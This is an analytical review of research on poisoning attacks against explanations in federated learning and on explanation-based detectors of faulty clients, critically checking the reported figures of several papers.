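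### Growth that cannot stay linear

Riya and colleagues also state that the loss of similarity grows roughly in proportion to both the share of malicious clients and the number of rounds. The growth cannot stay proportional, because SSIM never falls below −1 and so the loss cannot exceed 2. On CIFAR-10, the loss was 0.255 with 10% malicious clients after 20 rounds. With 50% malicious clients after 50 rounds, proportional growth would give a loss of about 3.2 (0.255 × 5 × 2.5), but the measured loss was 0.683.

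The rule also fails well below that limit. After 20 rounds, five times as many malicious clients caused 1.8 times the loss, and going from 20 to 50 rounds multiplied the loss by only about 1.5. An operator who extrapolated from a high share of malicious clients would therefore underestimate the effect of a low share, unless ordinary variation between runs accounts for much of the loss at 10%.

### What "accuracy above 96%" means

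According to the abstract, the attack kept classification accuracy above 96% on all datasets, but the clean models never reached 96%. They scored 64.7% after 20 rounds and 70.2% after 50 on CIFAR-10, about 61% to 62% on CIFAR-100, and at best 92.1% on Fire. The 96% must refer to the share of predictions that stayed unchanged, though that share was also lower on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds (about 94%) and on CIFAR-100 (between 92% and 93%).

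The paper defines unchanged predictions in two ways. In the text, the measure is how often the clean model gives the same answer to an image before and after recolouring, which would give no information about the poisoned model. In the caption of the results table, it is how often the poisoned model agrees with the model from the federation without attackers. That definition would make the claim strong, because two models that agree on 98% of images can differ in accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

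The results don't show which definition applies. On CIFAR-10 after 50 rounds, 98.2% of predictions stayed the same without malicious clients and 98.1% to 98.7% with them. Comparing the clean model with itself on the same images would have given 100%. The researchers attribute the gap to the random selection of clients, which would explain it if they had compared two separate training runs. But separate runs would also have produced different maps, and the SSIM of 1 rules that out, so the two columns of the table must come from different comparisons. The poisoned models plausibly predicted about as well as the clean ones, since their clients trained on correct labels, but the main results table does not list their accuracy on the true labels.

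### A changed map may be a faithful one

Riya and colleagues describe the effect as a loss of explanation fidelity. However, SSIM and peak overlap measure only agreement with the clean model's maps. If the poisoned model relies on the background, a map that highlights the background is faithful and gives an auditor a good reason to distrust the model. Such a model could fail when the background changes, for example when a fire occurs in a landscape unlike those in the training pictures.

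If the model still relies on the object but the map highlights something else, the map is misleading and the auditor might reject a sound model. A deletion test could show whether the model still relies on the object.

Some of the reported map changes occur with an unpoisoned model. In a preliminary test, the researchers explained the same clean model's predictions for an original and a recoloured picture. The average SSIM between the two maps was 0.43 to 0.50 across the four datasets, and every prediction stayed the same, as the selection method guarantees. This shows that Grad-CAM is sensitive to colour in the input, but not that a client can change how the global model explains an ordinary picture.

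They also report low similarity for other attribution methods, with an SSIM of 0.51 for Integrated Gradients. If this figure compares the clean and poisoned models on the same picture with the same baseline, the two models must compute different functions, and the explanation changed because the model changed. If it compares an original picture with a recoloured one, the attributions may differ simply because the inputs do.

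### Robust aggregation

The researchers repeated the attack with three alternatives to FedAvg. One of them, FLTrust, trains a model on a small trusted dataset at the server and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to the server's.

| Rule | SSIM | Peak overlap |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.551 | 41.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.667 | 58.2% |
| Median | 0.671 | 59.0% |
| FLTrust | 0.659 | 57.7% |

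All three rules reduced the loss in SSIM, but the size of the benefit depends on the SSIM between two honest runs, which is missing. The rules prevented about a quarter of the loss if that baseline is 1, and more than half if it is 0.75.

The table of these results does not give the dataset, the round or the share of malicious clients, and its FedAvg row does not match any of the main results. The row's overlap of 41.3% appears in the main results only for Fire, with 50% malicious clients after 50 rounds, but the SSIM there is 0.351 instead of 0.551. If 0.551 is a misprint for 0.351, the robust rules worked much better than the table suggests. Half the clients would then also be malicious, which is more than the median or trimmed mean can tolerate in theory, so some remaining damage would not be surprising.

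Robust rules plausibly offer only partial protection here. A malicious client trains normally on correctly labelled pictures, so its update may look like that of an honest client with unusual pictures. Even under the median, small shifts can add up over many rounds, as described in the theory section.

### Could a miscalibrated camera do the same?

Most pictures recoloured in the attack differed from the originals by less than 8 on CIEDE2000, a scale of perceived colour difference, and Riya and colleagues call the changes visually plausible. A badly adjusted camera could accidentally recolour all of one client's pictures, but it would change them all in much the same way, while the attacker chooses the most disruptive change for each picture.

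For comparison, the researchers recoloured pictures at random. Random changes strong enough to push SSIM below 0.6 severely reduced accuracy, while the selected changes never altered a prediction. The researchers conclude that the attack is targeted and that random recolouring is an uncontrolled disturbance. The difference arises partly because the attack method discards every change that alters a prediction.

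They apparently applied the random changes only to test pictures, so the comparison does not show what would happen if a client trained on such pictures. In that case the misclassifications might matter little, because each picture keeps its correct label and the model can learn to recognise the object in its new colours. Developers often recolour training pictures at random for this purpose.

A test of the separate parts of the attack is slightly more informative. On CIFAR-10 test pictures, a single kind of colour change gave an SSIM between 0.53 and 0.71, compared with 0.48 for the full attack. It succeeded on 52% to 83% of pictures, while the full attack succeeded on all of them. A camera fault resembles a single kind of change, so it might do less harm than the full attack, but it could still do some.

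To answer the question, one would have to train the same federation several times, with the affected clients' pictures unchanged, recoloured by a fixed shift, recoloured at random, or recoloured by the attack. The average colour difference should be the same in the last three. This experiment would also show whether the attacker's careful selection of colours matters. The attacker chooses them by their effect on the current model's map of the recoloured picture, but the damage is to a later model's explanations of ordinary pictures. The colours that most disrupt the first may not be the ones that most disrupt the second. If a fixed shift did nearly as much harm as the attack, checking cameras would be as important as looking for attackers.

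### False summaries of explanations

*Explainable Federated Learning via Global–Local Attribution Alignment* also tests attacks on the summaries of important features that clients send to the server. To make a summary, each client in the paper's method, xFedAlign, trains a small surrogate model to imitate the main model on the client's data. The client computes attributions for the surrogate, averages them for each class and scales them to add up to 1. It then keeps only the largest values, such as those for the top 128 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, and adds random noise.

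For each pixel, the shared reference is the median or trimmed mean of the clients' values, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. Because the clients adjust only their surrogates towards this reference, a client that sends false summaries can change other clients' explanations without changing the model being explained. The altered explanations then misdescribe the model, which is not necessarily true of Riya and colleagues' altered maps.

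As with model updates, the median protects the reference from a single false summary but can also remove honest information. If three of eight clients are clinics with unusual patients and only they find a certain feature important, the other five send nothing for it, so the median is zero, apart from noise. The researchers criticise plain averaging for diluting minority patterns, but an average would keep three eighths of this one. Their design also combines the median with secure aggregation, and the two conflict here as they do for model updates.

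### How many false summaries the median withstands

In the attribution-poisoning experiment, which used the MNIST handwritten digits, up to 40% of clients were malicious and inflated the importance of a fixed target regardless of their data. The researchers compared xFedAlign with four alternatives: FedAvg plus a separate explainer, clients that explain predictions on their own (Local-XAI), a server that averages the clients' attributions (FedAttr-Agg), and a simpler model whose weights serve as the explanation (Fed-XAI). They measured how much of the list of the 128 most important pixels changed. The table converts the appendix's figures into numbers of pixels.

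| Malicious clients | xFedAlign | The other four methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| 20% | 2 | 49 |
| 30% | 27 | 49 |
| 40% | 49 | 49 |

xFedAlign resisted the attack well at 20% and partly at 30%, but had no advantage at 40%. The paper's main summary hides this. It gives an average change of 12.2% of the list for xFedAlign and about 23% for the others on IID data, and these figures match the appendix's only if the average includes the case with no malicious clients.

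The main experiments use eight clients throughout, so malicious shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% correspond to 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2 clients. The researchers must have rounded these numbers. Depending on the rounding, the 20% and 30% settings could differ by one malicious client or none.

The common ceiling of 49 pixels is also odd. The malicious clients may always have promoted the same 49 pixels, perhaps a 7 × 7 square in a blank part of the picture. The damage could then never exceed 49 pixels, and a method that reached this number would have failed completely. This is a guess, but it would explain why adding more malicious clients made no difference. It is harder to explain why the results are whole numbers, since they are supposed to be averages over five runs that varied somewhat.

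It is also unclear why Local-XAI lost as many pixels as FedAttr-Agg, since its clients share no explanations and so cannot receive false ones. The attack as described also allows malicious clients to alter their training data, which could affect every method through the global model. If they did so here, the results combine both effects and do not show how much harm false summaries do by themselves.

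The researchers also measured how far the clients' explanations diverged from the shared reference, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. With 40% malicious clients, this divergence rose by 0.009 for xFedAlign and by 0.011 to 0.016 for the others. These small increases are only mildly reassuring, because the measure would also stay low if a false reference pulled every client's explanation in the same wrong direction.

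Random noise may also contribute to the resistance, as the researchers suggest, by making the summaries harder to manipulate precisely. But 128 values that add up to at most 1 cannot average more than 0.008, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Unless the software rescales the values first, the noise is more than ten times as large as the average value, and it is unclear how much information about the model the reference would still contain. The paper leaves the study of attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

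### Background data from the clients

SHAP needs background data even after training, and a federated server has none of its own. In *Federated SHAP*, Ducange, Marcelloni and colleagues let the clients build a shared background set. For tables of numbers, the clients jointly sort their records into clusters. Each client sends only totals for each cluster, the server computes the cluster centres, and 50 centres serve as the background data. For images, the clients jointly train a network that generates synthetic pictures.

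A shared set of background data ensures that everyone gets the same explanation for the same case. In tests with ten clients and non-IID data, it also brought the SHAP values closer to those of a central explainer with access to all the data. The discrepancy was up to three times smaller than with random background data for tabular data, and up to two times smaller for images. The results with random background data give a rough idea of how much unsuitable background data can distort an explanation.

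Ducange and colleagues assume that the data owners are honest. A single faulty client could reverse the sign of a feature's SHAP value. Suppose a linear model adds one point of risk for each degree of body temperature, and the average temperature in the background data is 37 °C. A patient with 39 °C then gets a SHAP value of +2 for temperature. Now suppose one of ten equally large hospitals submits its background temperatures in Fahrenheit, with an average of 98.6. If the explainer uses all the records, the background average becomes 43.2 and the patient's SHAP value becomes −4.2. The prediction is unchanged, but the fever now appears to lower the patient's risk.

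Clustering changes the size of the error. If the explainer weights all 50 centres equally and only one of them represents the Fahrenheit records, the background average is 38.2 and the SHAP value is still positive, at +0.8. If five centres represent those records, the SHAP value is −4.2 again. A malicious client could therefore gain influence by inventing records that take up as many centres as possible. In Ducange and colleagues' set-up, each feature has a known range, so the clients' software could detect a wrong unit but not false values within the range.

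The image method has an additional weakness because its clients train the picture generator with FedAvg. A client that can set the average in ordinary training can also set it in generator training. It would then corrupt the background for every later explanation, even if the classifier is sound.

When each client uses its own background data, errors in those data affect only that client's explanations, but explanations are inconsistent between clients. With a shared set, one client's error affects the explanations of all users. A server could reduce this risk by using a robust rule to combine the cluster statistics, but that might also remove the records of unusual patients from the background.

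### Clients that grade their own explanations

Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues, in *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations*, keep the background data separate and combine the explanations instead. When a user asks why the model made a prediction, the server sends the case to all clients. Each client computes SHAP values using its own background data and returns them to the server, which averages them.

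Because some clients know little about the kind of case being explained, the researchers let each client grade its explanation. The client replaces one feature at a time with that feature's local average and records the model's confidence. The grade is a correlation between −1 and 1, and it is high if confidence is lowest when the features with the highest scores are replaced. The server can give more weight to explanations with high grades or discard those with grades at or below zero. It can also average only the best quarter, which produced more faithful explanations than a plain average in every test with 12 or 16 clients. With 50 to 150 clients, grading made little difference.

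This method lets a dishonest client gain influence easily. In a plain average of 12 clients, each has a twelfth of the weight. If the server uses only the quarter with the best grades, a client that falsely reports a perfect grade is normally one of the three selected and has a third of the weight. Three such clients, a quarter of the federation, could fill all three places and completely determine the explanation. This would not change the model, and the three clients could have behaved honestly throughout training.

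The server could prevent false grades by computing them itself, since it has the model, the case and the submitted SHAP values. For each feature, it would need a replacement value and one model query, or more queries if each client's explanation required different replacement values. The server can therefore largely check these grades, which is rare for client reports in federated learning.

Checking the grades would not stop a client from exaggerating its scores, because a correlation stays the same when all scores are multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose 11 of 12 clients give age a score of 0.2 and blood pressure a score of 0.1. The twelfth has unusual patients and calculates 0.05 and 0.20, but its software reports percentages, so it sends 5 and 20. In the plain average, age now scores 0.6 and blood pressure about 1.8, so blood pressure appears about three times as important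 as age, although 11 clients found age twice as important. The medians would still be 0.2 and 0.1. Weighting by grade would not prevent this, because the mistake doesn't change the twelfth client's grade. A malicious client could inflate its scores in the same way on purpose.

These results were calculated rather than measured. Bonsignori and colleagues designed their weights for clients with uneven data and models, and their experiments vary the number of clients, the distribution of the data and the aggregation rule. The closest test with malicious clients is that of xFedAlign, because FedAttr-Agg also averages the clients' attributions. FedAttr-Agg lost 49 of its 128 most important pixels once the nominal share of malicious clients reached 20%, but it used Integrated Gradients, which needs no background data from the clients. The result therefore gives some reason to distrust plain averages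 of explanations, but it does not measure how much corrupted background data would harm SHAP.

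## Comparing the clients' own models: whether explanations reveal a bad client

Bhagoji and colleagues found that a poisoned global model's explanations can look almost the same as a clean model's. But a server that receives each client's model separately can generate explanations for each one before averaging, and look for a client whose explanations differ from the rest. Several groups have built detectors that do this and report very high success rates. Most of those rates were measured with severe faults, in federations that contained at least one bad client.

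### The common procedure

The detectors share four steps.

1. The server chooses one or more inputs, such as test images.
2. It runs them through every client's model and records attributions or the activity of the model's neurons.
3. It measures how much each client's record differs from the others.
4. It excludes the outliers from the average or gives them less weight.

The records are comparable because all client models have the same structure and started the round from the same global model. In *SHERPA*, Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues argue that comparing the weights directly is less reliable. A network whose two layers multiply by 2 and then by 3 computes the same result as one whose layers multiply by 3 and then by 2, although every weight differs. Conversely, an attacker can change only the last layer and leave most weights untouched.

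*FedDebug* compares active neurons, and SHERPA compares SHAP values. *Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called LayerCAM-AE to compare heat maps. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) compares counterfactuals, the smallest changes to an input that would change the prediction.

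| Method | Faults or attacks | Data | Clients | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDebug | wrong labels | CIFAR-10, FEMNIST | mostly 10 to 50 | finds one faulty client in 100% of tests, several with 90.3% accuracy |
| SHERPA | random or targeted wrong labels | digits, clothing, faces, network traffic | 10 to 100 | classifies 98% of clients correctly when 80% are poisoned |
| LayerCAM-AE | updates crafted to resemble honest ones | SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-100 and others | mostly 21 honest, 3 malicious | finds every attacker, with no false alarms, on SVHN and CIFAR-100 |
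| Federated Behavioural Planes | flipped labels, inverted training goal, noise, reversed updates | medical tables, small versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 | typically 5 honest, 1 malicious | global model up to 10 points more accurate than with the median under label flipping |

### Neurons that the other clients share

*FedDebug* looks for a faulty client without using test data or labels. The server generates random images, runs them through the client models and notes which neurons respond above a small threshold. It then leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models. The suspect is the client whose removal gives the highest count.

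Suppose clients A, B and C activate neurons {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 6}, while client D activates {1, 7, 8, 9}. The remaining clients share three neurons if the server leaves out D, but only neuron 1 if it leaves out any one of A, B or C. The server therefore picks D as the bad client.

The method found the single faulty client in all 36 configurations tested when all of that client's labels were wrong. When only 40% were wrong, the success rate in a federation of ten clients fell to about 58% with one type of network and 87.5% with another, compared with 10% for guessing. Missing such a weak fault may do little harm, since the fault barely lowered the global model's accuracy.

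To find several faulty clients, the server removes one suspected client and repeats the search. Accuracy averaged 90.3% but varied widely. With 30 clients, it was at least 97%. With 50 clients, it stayed above 95% for the DenseNet-121 network but was 50% to 80% for ResNet-50. The researchers attribute such differences partly to the smaller amount of data per client. In a test with 400 clients, two of them faulty, accuracy was 75%.

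The search always returns a client, even if all of them are honest, so its accuracy measures how well it identifies a bad client when there is one. This is reasonable for the intended use, in which a developer starts the search after noticing a problem such as a high training loss. But the search would be a poor basis for automatically excluding a client in every round.

### SHAP values in the wrong cluster

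In SHERPA, the server computes SHAP values for each client's model, which gives one explanation per class for each sample input. A clustering algorithm then groups similar explanations. Honest clients' explanations for the digit 1 should form one group and those for 7 another. If a client swapped these labels in its training data, its explanation for 1 is grouped with the honest clients' explanations for 7. Explanations from clients that trained on random labels tend to form a separate group that mixes all the classes.

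SHERPA looks for groups with mixed classes instead of small groups, so it can work even when most clients are bad. With 16 of 20 clients poisoned on MNIST, it found all 16 and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest ones. Krum and the median have no guarantee when that many clients are poisoned.

However, the published rule appears unable to detect the label swap. It gives a suspicion point to every client with an explanation in a mixed group, and excludes clients with more points than average. In the example, every client, honest or not, has one explanation in each of the two mixed groups, so all the scores are equal and no client is excluded. Sandeepa and colleagues illustrate the swap with a plot of the groups, but their detection rates for four datasets come from tests with random labels. Their software may use a different rule from the published one.

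False alarms were common on some data. When half of 20 clients had random labels, SHERPA flagged none of the honest clients on MNIST and 6% on Fashion-MNIST, but 16.4% and 24.4% on two sets of network traffic. The traffic tasks have only two classes, which gives the clustering less information. More sample inputs can help, although the traffic tests already used ten. In a two-class task with photographs of faces, accuracy rose from 56% with one sample to 94% with five.

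*Data poisoning detection in federated learning* (Khuu, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) also uses SHAP values, but passes them to support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, to separate label-flipping clients from honest ones. These classifiers usually learn from examples of both groups, so they might not recognise an attack unlike those in their training data.

### Heat maps that are hard to reconstruct

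LayerCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each location in a feature map separately, which gives a finer heat map. Zheng and colleagues use it to make one heat map per client from a single test image. They then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, on all the maps together. Most maps come from honest clients, so the autoencoder reconstructs those best. The server flags a client if its map's reconstruction error is more than β standard deviations above the mean. A vote over three rounds reduces the effect of a single odd map.

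The three attackers in the main experiments eavesdropped on the honest updates and kept their own updates close to the global model. As a result, Multi-Krum detected only 6% to 10% of them, fewer than random selection would. LayerCAM-AE detected all of them, on both IID and non-IID data and with two types of network. In one run, the attackers' maps had an error of 0.214, about 30 times the error of the honest clients' maps.

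These extreme maps may partly explain why there were no false alarms, because they raise the detection threshold. With three errors of 0.214 and 21 of 0.007, the mean is 0.033 and the standard deviation is 0.068. This puts the threshold at 0.10 for β = 1, far above any honest client's error. Without attackers, the threshold would be just above the honest clients' average. If their errors followed a normal distribution, about 16% of honest maps would exceed it in a given round, or 2% at β = 2. All the detection scores come from federations with attackers, so the false-alarm rate without attackers is unknown.

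Each attacker also raises the threshold for detecting the others. If a share p of clients sends equally odd maps and the honest maps all have similar errors, the attackers' errors lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. This is 2.6 for 3 attackers among 24 clients but only 1 when half the clients are malicious. With β = 2, the server would miss all the attackers once they made up 20% of clients. Zheng and colleagues got perfect scores with three attackers for β between 1 and 2, but missed a sixth of the attackers with β = 2.5.

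### Counterfactuals and errors

Suppose a patient has a blood sugar reading of 100 and every client's model predicts that the patient is healthy. Most models would change their prediction at a reading of about 125, but one client's model would change its prediction only at 180. These readings are the models' counterfactuals, and they distinguish that client from the others even though all the predictions agree.

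In Fenoglio and colleagues' design, each client trains a small network that generates counterfactuals and sends it to the server with its model. The server compares the clients' counterfactuals and their errors on its own validation data, usually 250 examples, and averages the resulting scores over 30 rounds. It then gives clients with low scores less weight, so the main results are accuracies of the global model, not detection rates.

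The method generally beat Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, though the trimmed mean did better against reversed updates on the small MNIST set. The method's largest advantage over the median, 16 points, came when there was no attack. This fits Karimireddy and colleagues' finding that robust rules can lose a lot of accuracy when honest clients' data differ.

Counterfactuals and errors can reveal different faults. If a client reverses both labels in the blood sugar example, its model still changes its prediction at 125, so the counterfactual stays the same and only the errors reveal the fault. But errors alone can make honest clients look faulty. Fenoglio and colleagues found that some honest clients with unusual data had consistently low accuracy on the server's examples, and that in runs without an attack, counterfactuals alone often worked better than both measures together.

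They also plotted how each client's behaviour changed over the rounds. A client that sent noise moved randomly around the global model, while one that reversed its updates moved in the opposite direction each time. These paths may help an operator identify the type of fault, but not the intent behind it.

### Why the global model's explanations can still look clean

These detectors can succeed despite Bhagoji and colleagues' similar-looking maps, partly because averaging dilutes a single client's fault. In a linear model with ten equally weighted clients, a fault that shifts one client's attribution by 1 shifts the global model's attribution by only 0.1. Boosting the update by ten restores the full shift of 1 in the global model, but the client's own attribution then shifts by 10. The fault should therefore be much easier to recognise in the client's model than in the global model. The advantage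 is smaller against Bhagoji and colleagues' alternating attack, which keeps the malicious client's own model close to normal.

The comparisons also differ in method. Bhagoji and colleagues looked at maps for one target picture, while the detectors calculate distances and can pick up differences too small to see. This matters less for LayerCAM-AE, since the attackers' heat maps in that study were visibly different.

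The type of attack probably matters more. Bhagoji and colleagues' attacker changed the model's prediction for a single picture, while the clients in the detection experiments mostly had wrong labels for whole classes or sent updates that damaged the entire model. An attack on one picture might leave the client's explanations normal for every other input, and the server would then find it only if it happened to test that picture. None of the four studies tried this attack. Applying their detectors to the malicious client's own model in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiment would test this directly.

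### False alarms on honest clients with unusual data

Researchers have tested, though not thoroughly, whether detectors wrongly flag honest clients with unusual data. *FedDebug*'s non-IID experiments gave clients different amounts of data but assigned the classes at random, which is a mild test. LayerCAM-AE's test on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, was harder. Some honest clients had no examples of the class in the server's test image, so their heat maps looked odd.

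Zheng and colleagues report that LayerCAM-AE flagged 23.8% of honest clients in this test, or about five of 21. They also report that it classified 98.8% of all clients correctly, which would mean it flagged at most 1.4% of honest clients. The two figures cannot both be right, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain, although their explanation for the false alarms is plausible. Using images from many classes instead of one might reduce them.

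Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera (2024) designed the detector in *RAB²-DEF* specifically to spare such clients. The server approximates each client's model near a test image with a simple linear model, whose weights show which pixels matter. It then measures how similar each client's explanations are to those of the other clients. The server excludes a client if its distance from the most typical client is more than about three times the average distance. If these distances vary as the researchers assume, this rule would still exclude about 5% of honest clients per round.

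They compared RAB²-DEF with DDaBA, a similar method that judges clients by accuracy. The federations apparently included five attackers and five honest clients with skewed data. The table shows how many of each the server discarded per round on average, as a range across three image datasets.

| Attack | Attackers, DDaBA | Attackers, RAB²-DEF | Skewed honest clients, DDaBA | Skewed honest clients, RAB²-DEF |
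|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 4.87–4.92 | 4.43–4.95 | 0.93–1.18 | 0.12–0.23 |
| Random weights | 4.96 | 4.88–4.96 | 0.25–0.31 | 0–0.03 |
| Backdoor | 3.39–3.83 | 4.18–4.65 | 0.98–1.72 | 0.20–0.31 |

RAB²-DEF discarded far fewer honest clients and found about as many attackers, or more for backdoor attacks. This is the best evidence that explanations can separate unusual clients from malicious ones better than accuracy can. But in the worst rounds, RAB²-DEF still discarded three of the skewed clients.

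The skewed clients also had better models with RAB²-DEF than with DDaBA. Under label flipping on CIFAR-10, their average accuracy was 88.0% with RAB²-DEF and 75.9% with DDaBA. Some of these gains are hard to explain, because under the random-weights attack on CIFAR-10, DDaBA discarded only 0.31 skewed clients per round, yet the skewed clients' accuracy was 14 points lower than with RAB²-DEF.

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues give one example of why the method works. For a picture of the digit 0, an ordinary client's model and that of a client with skewed data both relied on the digit's outline, although the latter had learned less. The important pixels for the attackers' models were scattered. But if a clinic's patients show a disease through a different sign, its model would rely on different features, and its explanations could look like an outlier's even though the clinic is honest. The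 paper gives no figure for how skewed the data were, so it is unclear how close the tests came to this case.

### Secure aggregation and the privacy of clients

All these detectors need access to individual client models, which secure aggregation hides. None of the studies tested a way to resolve this conflict. Fenoglio and colleagues leave two other privacy techniques to future work: computing on encrypted models, and having each client add random noise. Noise would also change honest clients' explanations and might hide a faulty client.

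A server could in principle use secure aggregation within small groups and explain each group's average model. In a linear model, averaging five clients would reduce one client's deviation to a fifth. If the result were unusual, the server would also have to suspect the four honest clients.

Removing poisoned clients can itself protect privacy against other clients, though not against the server. Sandeepa and colleagues simulated an attacker who mislabels faces with black hair and watches for the global model to recover, which reveals that an honest client has trained on such faces. The attacker's guesses were right 85.2% of the time, but only 31.6% after SHERPA removed the poisoned clients. The other scores after removal match those of an attack model that always gives the same answer, so the attacker no longer learned anything.

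### Clients that disguise their explanations

A client that knows how the server looks for outliers could try to make its explanations look normal. None of these studies tested such a client. The attackers in Zheng and colleagues' experiments kept their weights close to the global model's but did not adjust their heat maps. Every client can compute the global model's heat maps, so the attackers could have adjusted their own by adding a training penalty for differing from them.

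With SHAP, this disguise limits the damage an attacker can do, because the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the background data. If that average stays the same, the attacker cannot change the output for one of the server's test inputs without changing at least one score. The attacker can still change predictions for inputs the server does not test, such as those with a backdoor trigger. LayerCAM heat maps offer less protection because their values do not have to add up to a total set by the model's output.

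Fenoglio and colleagues' method has another weakness, because the clients supply the networks that generate their counterfactuals. A malicious client could send a network whose counterfactuals resemble those of honest clients. The server could partly guard against this by checking that each counterfactual changes the prediction of that client's model.

Riya and colleagues' colour attack might be easier to detect in the malicious client's own model than in the averaged model. But a detector loose enough not to exclude an honest client with a badly adjusted camera might also fail to exclude this attacker.
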